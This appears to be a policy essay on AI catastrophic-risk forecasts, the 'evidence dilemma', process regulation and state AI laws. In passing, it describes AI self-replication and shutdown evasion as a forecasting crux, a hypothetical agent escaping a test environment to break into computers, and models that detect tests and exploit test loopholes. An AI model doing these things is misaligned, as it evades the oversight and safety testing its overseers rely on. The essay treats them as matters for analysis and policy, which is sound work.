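A forecaster's current estimate of AI risk should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Otherwise, her forecasts would contradict each other. If she expects, on balance, to be more worried in 2030, she ought to be more worried already.

The event would move her by almost 19 points, a large change of mind. But she thinks it probably won't happen, in which case she'll move by less than 5 points.

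To measure how much she can expect to learn, Rosenberg and colleagues ask how far the answer would reduce her uncertainty. In information theory, the uncertainty in a probability p is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.244 when her probability is 25 percent. The likelier answer raises her probability to 29.7 percent, which is closer to even odds, so her uncertainty rises slightly to 0.264. The other answer lowers her probability to 6.2 percent and her uncertainty to 0.101. Her average uncertainty after the answer is about 0.232, only 5 percent lower than before. An oracle who told her whether AI will cause a catastrophe would reduce it to zero. The best crux on the list reduced uncertainty by about 5 percent as much as such an oracle would for the median concerned participant, and by about 10 percent as much for the median skeptic.

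Skeptics should expect smaller changes in their estimates, in absolute terms. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already accounts for the full 0.1 percent.

None of this is peculiar to AI. If two people who disagree strongly both expected the answer to a single question to settle the matter, they would probably disagree less already. Everything we learn by 2030 could still close more than 5 percent of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues never asked how participants would react if several surprising things happened together, and that might move them much further than any one would.

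### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the two groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project will conclude that the best AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Some version of this question was the best crux available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

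Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gives the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael gives it 31.5 percent, which the researchers combine into about 22 percent. At that probability, the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than now. The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a slightly larger reduction of about 5 percent, or 1.2 points.

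The table also shows that proof of dangerous capabilities would push these two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They would come closer only if nobody found the capabilities by the end of 2030. A government that wanted to wait for the evidence most likely to reconcile them would therefore have to wait more than seven years, until 2031.

Blake is less responsive than many skeptics. The median skeptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if evaluators found the capabilities, but gave such a finding only a 1 percent chance. Some concerned participants thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would be mildly reassuring because it would show that evaluators could catch the problem in time.

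The same thing happened when participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Ten said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of how powerful the AI had become. A government could wait decades for that evidence and then find that people still disagreed about what it meant.

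Asking experts might not help. Among the questions due to be resolved by 2030, each group found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, this meant a rise in superforecasters' estimates of the risk. For concerned participants, it meant at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, saying they had halved their estimates. But seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said that result wouldn't change their views at all. So an official panel drawn from one camp would probably persuade only that camp.

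All these figures depend on people's ability to predict their own reactions, which may be poor. One question was about two separate events in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37 percent if this happened. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17 percent, so the same sort of disaster that had first raised their estimate of the risk now lowered it. Concerned participants also mostly expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but three of them later lowered their forecasts because of political attention to AI.

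### What lay beneath the forecasts

Despite their different headline numbers, both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. The median skeptic put the probability at 90 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The skeptics' median estimate was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent.

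But the two groups expected these harms at very different times. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome before 2100 at 35 percent, and the skeptics put it at 7.6 percent. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and companies would be slow to adopt even very good AI.

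A reader of the institute's summary complained that the focus on extinction was confusing, since they thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The survey partly supports this, as the groups' estimates on the broader question differ by a factor of about five before 2100, compared with more than 150 on existential catastrophe.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about how fast the world changes. Skeptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. Both groups appealed to past experience, and both face the reference class problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

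The groups also disagreed about how much weight to give theoretical arguments with many steps. Skeptics shared Hume's suspicion of long chains of reasoning. They pointed out that many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died. Concerned participants replied that many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

Suppose there are four safeguards against catastrophe, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of failing. If catastrophe requires all four to fail, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If one failure is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. Two people can therefore agree on each safeguard's chance of failing and still disagree about the overall risk as much as the skeptics and the concerned group do.

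Finally, they disagreed about who has the burden of proof. Everyone agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but not on which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely alongside something much smarter than they are. Each side therefore expected the other to prove its case and thought it had not done so.

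### Whether this is a dispute about knowledge

A foundations-first writer could say that they have been warning about this problem. The two groups disagree about how far to trust an untested argument, which is a question about knowledge. One skeptic objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence", and no new fact about AI would directly answer that objection.

All 22 participants worked within roughly the same theory of knowledge. They expressed their beliefs as probabilities, said how new evidence would change them, and mostly kept the probabilities consistent. This is Bayesian practice, whether or not they accepted the philosophy, yet the two groups' median probabilities still differed by a factor of about 170 at the end. Officially adopting Bayesianism would therefore not help a government know which group to believe.

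The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational Bayesians can't disagree if they start from identical probabilities and their current beliefs are common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful in practice. It was plainly false in this study, because people who disagree about which claim is extraordinary are starting from different probabilities.

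Popper's philosophy wouldn't settle the matter either, because a convinced Popperian could side with the skeptics or with the concerned group. The skeptics sound like Popperians when they dismiss untested theories, but they also rely on how often things have happened before. That is induction, which Popper rejected. The concerned group reasons from an explanation to an outcome nobody has experienced, much as Deutsch recommends, though he rejects their conclusion.

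Most of these differences look more like background judgments that experience can correct, at least slowly. The speed of change is a factual matter, and every year of AI development adds some evidence about it. Trust in long theoretical arguments could be tested too, by collecting past arguments of this kind about other technologies and counting how many turned out to be right. Rosenberg and colleagues want to find out whether people who trust such arguments are better or worse forecasters, and whether the same split appears in debates unrelated to AI.

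The researchers also wonder whether conscientiousness explains part of the gap between the two sides, because skeptics were more likely to finish their tasks on time and to answer emails.

A misplaced burden of proof is harder to correct with evidence, because no observation can establish whether advanced AI should be compared with earlier technologies or with the arrival of a new species.

The project supports the weak demand that people state their assumptions. Before the project, a skeptic and a concerned participant might have argued for years about whether AI progress was impressive. Writing down what would change their minds showed that much of that argument was irrelevant.

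### Where the evidence stands now

Some evidence has arrived since 2023. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. This should make people somewhat less confident that AI will develop slowly.

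By the participants' own account, the Erdős proof of January 2026 should not change anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk much, even if it counts as AI solving a new mathematical problem. One of the project's questions was whether AI would solve such problems by 2030. If it did, the median skeptic would put the risk at 0.12 percent, compared with 0.10 percent if it didn't. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried if it did, putting the risk at 20 percent instead of about 24.

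The crux on dangerous capabilities matters more, and it's unclear whether AI has already met its conditions. The answer can't be no before December 31, 2030. For the answer to be yes, an evaluator has to conclude that the best models have all three abilities, and no single incident counts as that finding.

Suppose an AI agent gets out of a test environment and breaks into another company's computers. It has acquired resources, at least for a while, and evaded some controls. But it may not have copied itself, and it may have stopped as soon as an engineer switched it off. A concerned participant could reasonably see most of the crux here. A skeptic could reply that the agent was only pursuing a task somebody gave it, and that people contained it.

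The wording leaves room for this kind of argument. One skeptic in the project predicted that the answer for a model might be "Yes, but only barely", and that people would then strengthen their safeguards. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong argued that, for models built to run on specialized hardware, one version of the criteria was much harder to meet than the rest and would take a team of human engineers. An evaluator using that version could still decide that a model didn't qualify after it had done several alarming things.

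Rosenberg and colleagues stopped recording forecasts at the end of May 2023, so their data can't show whether later events changed anyone's mind. The obvious next step would be to ask the same 22 people the same questions again. Comparing their new answers with their old ones would show whether they had reacted to the evidence as they said they would, or had found reasons not to.

Illinois has not waited for evidence to settle the dispute. Its audits begin three years before the deadline for the dangerous-capabilities crux. Its yearly reports on safety incidents, due from 2029, may supply some of the evidence the two groups lack.

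## How much evidence should a government need before it acts?

A government that regulates AI early, as Illinois did, has to rely on thin evidence, but if it waits for better evidence, it may act too late. The International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on advanced AI for governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 edition's explanation that early measures might turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce a risk if AI's abilities suddenly jumped.

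A year later, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) said the report's purpose was to help policymakers navigate this dilemma. They described the downside of acting early a little differently, as "entrenching ineffective interventions", so the worry was now that a bad rule would stay in force. They narrowed the new edition to risks from the most capable systems, where the evidence is thinnest, and added forecasts and scenarios. But they made no policy recommendations, so governments still have to choose for themselves.

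Bengio and colleagues also report that more models can now tell a test from real use, and that more of them exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. This makes waiting less attractive, because a government may get many more test results without much better evidence.

### The case for evidence-based AI policy

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist and a lead writer of the California report, published a call for evidence-based AI policy with 16 colleagues in 2024. A group of 20, again led by him, published a longer version in July 2025. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, was in both groups.

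Fields disagree about what counts as evidence. Health officials usually want randomized trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. AI has no settled standard. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues accept a broad range of evidence, including historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage. But physicists can predict this because they have a very good theory of nuclear weapons, and nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI.

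Bommasani's group wants officials to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a model gives a would-be poisoner nothing he couldn't find with a search engine, its marginal risk is small. The group also wants governments to act where there is good evidence for a remedy, even if that means acting somewhere other than the AI company. Better computer security, for example, would help against hackers whether or not they use AI. The group also favors "if-then" rules, which set out in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears, because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on how to respond to it.

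They also argue that policy should help produce evidence faster. Governments could encourage developers to test models before release, make the largest companies publish more about their safety practices, and collect reports of harm after release. They could also give legal protection to outside researchers, who often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out whether someone could misuse it. This usually breaks the company's terms of service, and the company can ban them for it.

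### The reply from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, February 2025) criticizes the 2024 version, which held that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues think this order is backwards, because governments often need a rule before they can get the evidence.

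They argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can quickly test whether a model will insult an ethnic group, but finding subtler prejudice in the words the model associates with that group takes much more work. And many AI researchers depend on the industry. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study which found that 88 percent of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies.

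A danger without precedent is even harder to find in the record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. But some of the engineers did give warnings, partly because they had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and managers overruled them. Unlike Russell's chicken, the managers had evidence of the danger. The case is therefore a better argument for heeding warnings than for acting without evidence.

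Casper and colleagues rely most on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues put both statements next to a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

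The resemblance to tobacco is uncomfortable, but it proves less than it seems to. We remember tobacco because the danger was real, but companies presumably also ask for more proof when a danger is imaginary. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so by 1965 the evidence met any reasonable standard. The problem was that the industry refused to accept it, rather than that the standard was too high. The history does support suspicion of anyone who asks for more evidence while controlling who can collect it.

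That suspicion extended to the 2024 paper. Casper and colleagues found that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the paper had not disclosed those ties.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

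They list 15 goals for process regulation:

| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that studies AI risks and tests systems |
| Documentation | Model registration; basic information and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Accountability | Publication of these documents, with full copies for regulators; power for courts to compare a company's documents with those of its competitors |
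| Other duties and protections | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

Most of the list concerns documentation because companies often have good reason not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice will have few written records of its own dangers. If the law requires the documents and lets courts and the public read them, the company has a reason to look for problems and deal with them.

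Casper and colleagues then checked seven governments against the list, as things stood in February 2025. The European Union had at least partly met 14 of the 15 goals. The United Kingdom had met only one, by setting up an institute. The United States also had an institute, but otherwise only proposals. No government had given courts the power to compare companies' documents. None had fully required independent risk assessments, though Illinois has now roughly done so. Brazil's score is too high, because they counted its AI bill as enacted when only the Senate had passed it.

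Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that all this would burden developers, and they reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. The second is that the documents will lead to stricter rules later. They answer that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy should want.

They are less convincing when they call the downside of rules such as registration "practically negligible", because paperwork that has little to do with danger can give people false reassurance.

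### Where the two papers agree

By July 2025 the two groups held similar positions. Bommasani's group now cited tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings against using "evidence-based policy" as an excuse for inaction. They had replaced some vague milestones from 2024 with specific recommendations, several of which are also on Casper's list, and they disclosed their industry ties. Both groups want outside testing, more disclosure and incident reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also supports these measures and asks governments for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure".

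Casper and colleagues still disagree with Bommasani's group about thresholds based on computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the Illinois Act. Casper's group defends these thresholds as perhaps the only workable measure until governments can test models well themselves, while Bommasani's group warns against relying on them absolutely.

Neither group explains how strong the evidence must be before a government adopts an expensive rule. Philosophers of science have worked on a more general version of this question since the 1950s.

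### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we rightly demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

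Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. This is an attractive division of labor, and the International AI Safety Report attempts something close to it. But Rudner had anticipated the reply. On his view, a scientist who reports a probability of 3 percent has accepted the hypothesis that 3 percent is the right figure, and she could be wrong about that too.

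Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumors, because some slides were borderline. A pathologist who calls every borderline case a tumor will probably exaggerate the danger, while one who never does will probably understate it, and either choice can harm someone.

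AI evaluators face borderline cases too. If a model gives a tester half of a dangerous recipe, with a mistake in it, someone has to decide whether that counts as help. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the danger was real, but they evidently thought that missing a real danger would be worse than adding unnecessary safeguards.

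### A rule for when to act

The simplest way to make this precise is to compare costs. Suppose that without any new measure there is a probability p of a loss L. A measure that costs C would certainly prevent it. If the government acts, it pays C. If it doesn't, it loses pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, which means when

p > C/L

The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk covers property damage starting at $1 billion. If a measure costing $20 million would prevent a loss of that size, the threshold for acting is a probability of 20/1,000, or 2 percent. A government that puts the probability at 3 percent should act, even though it believes there is a 97 percent chance that the loss would not have happened anyway.

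Few measures work every time. If this one prevents a fraction e of such losses, the government saves epL on average, and the threshold rises to C/(eL). A measure that stops one loss in four is worth its cost only if the probability of disaster is above 8 percent. If it stops one in twenty, the threshold is 40 percent. If it stops one in fifty, the threshold is 100 percent, so it isn't worth the money even if the disaster is certain.

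Evidence about whether a policy works matters as much as evidence about the danger it addresses, though people argue about it much less. More than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), and hardly anyone tests whether they work.

The same arithmetic can be used to work out what a study would be worth. Suppose the government puts the probability of the $1 billion loss at 10 percent. It thinks the $20 million measure is equally likely to be worthless or to prevent half of such losses, so on average the measure prevents a quarter of them. That saves $25 million, a net gain of $5 million. Now suppose the government could first run a study to find out whether the measure works. If it works, the government saves $50 million for $20 million, a net gain of $30 million. If it doesn't, the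 government doesn't spend the $20 million. The average gain is now $15 million, so it would be worth paying up to $10 million for the study, provided the results arrive before the disaster.

This supports Casper and colleagues' argument about rules that produce evidence, but it also shows that their distinction between process and substance is only a rough guide to how much evidence a rule needs. The threshold depends on how much the rule costs and how much harm it prevents. Registering a model is cheap, so a small risk can justify it. Months of outside assessment before every release would also be process regulation, but could easily cost a company more than a ban on one narrow use.

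The rule can also account for marginal risk. If criminals would have a 1 percent chance of causing the loss with a search engine and a 3 percent chance with AI, regulating AI can reduce the risk by at most two percentage points. A government that used the full 3 percent would overestimate the benefit of regulation.

The rule needs a probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify for extinction. It treats a billion dollars of damage as no worse than a billion dollars of compliance costs. It also ignores whether a mistake can be undone and who bears the costs and losses. Companies bear most of C, while L may fall on people who never used their products. A company would therefore set the threshold higher than the public would, which is one reason to be wary when it asks for more evidence.

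### The precautionary principle

People who want early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, but they mean different things by it. In its mildest form, which governments agreed to at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The C/L rule already implies this, since p can be above C/L and still far below 100 percent.

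The Wingspread Statement, written by scientists and activists in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. Under the rule, this means the government should act unless someone shows that p is below the threshold. This can make a great difference for AI, because often nobody can show whether p is above or below the threshold.

The strongest version would have governments act against any possible catastrophe, however unlikely. That amounts to treating L as infinite, so C/L is zero and any positive probability is enough. The writer Nassim Taleb and several colleagues defended something like this in 2014, but only for risks of irreversible ruin on a very large scale. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning fails for such risks because a society that keeps taking small chances of ruin will eventually be ruined.

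The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions also carry risks, so the strong principle forbids them too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany closed nuclear plants as a precaution, and power companies replaced some of the electricity by burning coal, which causes deadly air pollution. Strict limits on AI might similarly delay a vaccine against the next pandemic. If an AI disaster and a pandemic are both possible and both count as infinitely bad, the principle requires a government both to restrict AI and not to restrict it.

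When losses are finite, the difficulty goes away, because a government can add the measure's own risks to its cost. Suppose the $20 million measure that stops one loss in four also has a 1 percent chance of causing a separate loss of $500 million. That adds $5 million to its expected cost and raises the threshold from 8 to 10 percent. This seems the right way to treat Sunstein's objection, which is a reason to count the risks of both acting and not acting but doesn't favor doing nothing.

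### Construct validity

Any estimate of p for AI depends heavily on test scores, so it matters whether the tests measure what people say they measure. Psychologists call this property construct validity. A "construct" is something that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence, unlike arithmetic accuracy, which you can measure by counting the right answers.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford, advise officials to ask what exactly a company is claiming, what it actually tested, and whether the two match. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that even experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65 percent of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that someone might base on a high score:

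- The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. The score mostly supports this.
- It can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences. This needs more evidence, for example from medicine and engineering, and from questions without a list of answers to choose from.
- It can reason at a graduate level in general. The score largely fails to support this, because nobody has shown that the same ability carries over to logic puzzles or philosophy.

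They admit that their grading is subjective. They also consider other kinds of validity, including whether a test covers all the relevant cases and whether its results hold up in other settings. They want developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before deploying a system in a critical area such as healthcare. This is close to the weak demand that people state their assumptions, and it needs no theory of knowledge beyond what psychologists have used for decades.

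The brief is mostly about companies that exaggerate what their models can do, but for a regulator, accepting a false claim of safety may be the more dangerous mistake. As with the Illinois audits, if a model can recognize a test, a thousand refusals in testing are weak evidence that it will refuse requests from the public. Safety tests may also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability.

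Inductive risk also applies to test scores. A regulator should want better proof of validity for a weapons test than for a chemistry exam, because a misleading score on the weapons test could lead to deaths, while one on the exam may cost an investor some money.

### Who supplies the evidence

Most countries, including some advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters report in The Standard. They depend on a few international bodies and national institutes.

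The International AI Safety Report is the oldest of the international efforts. The UK government commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023 (UK government, 2025). The government has agreed to provide the report's secretariat until it has a permanent host. More than 100 experts contribute. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominate advisers, who comment on the science, but the writers decide what to include. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also review drafts.

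The UN General Assembly created its own AI panel in 2025 with a strictly scientific mandate, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and published their first findings on July 1, 2026. Their central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The page also describes an "evidence challenge", which is the risk of waiting too long, one half of the evidence dilemma.

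The panel's method makes this problem worse. Its co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that it included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This protects the panel's reputation, but the risks that experts disagree about most are often the extreme ones. A government would be wrong to conclude that a danger is improbable just because the panel left it out. The panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will have doubled nearly three times since the first report. The panel also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, which may help.

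At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's findings alone can't justify that advice. They are evidence about how likely and how bad the harms are, but whether to act now also depends on what a particular measure would cost and whether it would work.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a government shouldn't treat agreement between the two as entirely independent evidence.

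Both bodies mainly review other people's research. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test models themselves, sometimes before release. The quality of their results depends on how much access they get. Bommasani's group wants all outside testers to publish how much time and access they had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to report unfavorable results.

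### A consensus of AI researchers

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that researchers produce plenty of evidence and the International AI Safety Report brings it together, but nobody organizes AI scientists to work out what they agree on. He proposes that NeurIPS, an AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, should do it. It could begin with a standing working group, a special track for policy papers, and debates with surveys of the participants before and after. He wrote the proposal before the UN set up its panel.

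Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its scientists discuss a question until they agree and don't vote on it. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, and they may record dissent. Governments go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. Bommasani admits that critics think the panel plays down extreme possibilities because it seeks consensus, and that AI experts disagree most about such possibilities.

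Bommasani answers two objections. Some researchers will say that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope, but the conference already accepts papers on it. Others will say that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed too, and that people with very different fears can still agree on how to measure things.

A harder problem is that NeurIPS depends on the AI industry for much of its funding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were also among the 20 organizations with the most papers there in 2023. Bommasani believes the conference can manage these ties in much the same way as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to someone else, whereas it may be hard to find enough leading AI researchers with no ties to the companies that a consensus would affect.

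He suggests starting with the technical questions of which tests deserve trust and how to set thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations. Researchers could make progress on both, for example by finding out how often a model below the threshold is as dangerous as one above it. A state also has to decide how many dangerous models it should be willing to miss in order to spare harmless ones an audit. That is a different kind of question, and researchers' votes on it should count for no more than anyone else's.

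## What do existing AI rules assume about knowledge?

Legislators and AI companies have had to choose thresholds, such as 10²⁶ operations, without waiting for researchers to agree on them. Each choice depends on a belief about AI. So for any AI rule, we can ask what must be true for the rule to make sense, what observation would show that it's false, who could then change the rule, and how quickly.

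The table lists answers to these questions for six laws or bills and two company policies. SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 813 are from California, SB 315 is the Illinois Act, and the RAISE Act is New York's law on the most capable models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out what each company will do if its models become dangerous. Few of these documents state their assumptions, so the second and third columns are partly interpretation.

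| Rule | What has to be true | What would show it is false | Who can change the rule | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The most dangerous models take the most computing power and money to train | A cheap model with equally dangerous abilities | A state agency for the computing threshold, the legislature for the rest | By regulation, from 2027 |
| SB 53 (2025) | The main danger comes from large developers, and publicity makes them more careful | A catastrophe caused by a small developer's model, or by a company that followed its published plans | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | At the pace of ordinary legislation |
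| SB 813 (2026) | Some auditors can assess AI risks well enough for the state to recognize them | Recognized auditors who miss dangers or contradict each other about the same model | A state agency, for the criteria | Criteria due by 2028, then regular reviews |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Heavy use of computing power in training is a sign of large-scale risk, unless someone shows otherwise | A harmless model above the threshold or a dangerous one below it | The European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission acts, and sooner for a single model |
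| OpenAI's framework | Tests reveal a dangerous ability before it does harm | Severe harm from a model that tested below the threshold | OpenAI | At any time |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | A company that pauses alone does little good if its rivals are close behind | A lone pause that led rivals to slow down | Anthropic | At any time |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | The legislature, with a state office that can make rules | By regulation for some details |
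| SB 315 (2026) | Companies that follow their own safety plans are safer than those that don't | Incidents just as common at companies that pass their audits | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2029 | At the pace of ordinary legislation |

### California's first attempt

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

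The bill's writers expected the computing threshold to go out of date, so they let a state agency reset it from 2027. But to be covered, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could change that figure, except for inflation adjustments. If someone had found a way to train a dangerous model for $50 million, the agency could not have brought it under the law.

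Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

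Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, objected in a statement from his office that the Governor was claiming both that the bill didn't go far enough and that it went too far. He called any suggestion that it lacked empirical support "patently absurd".

Newsom's two complaints are compatible, however. If computing power is a poor guide to danger, a threshold based on it will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. But Newsom gave no evidence that it is a poor guide. He wrote only that smaller models "may emerge" as equally dangerous, which is a conjecture about the future, like the bill's own threshold. It is fair to criticize one conjecture with another, but Newsom asked for empirical evidence only from the bill's side. He also wrote that adaptability was critical without mentioning that the agency could have reset the computing threshold.

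The veto therefore seems to have resulted more from argument and politics than from any new finding about AI. Newsom asked three academics to study the question, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. According to Fortune (2024), Li had vocally opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million.

### The expert report and SB 53

The final version of the group's report, from June 2025, described the kind of trajectory Newsom had asked to see. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and even since their own draft in March. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

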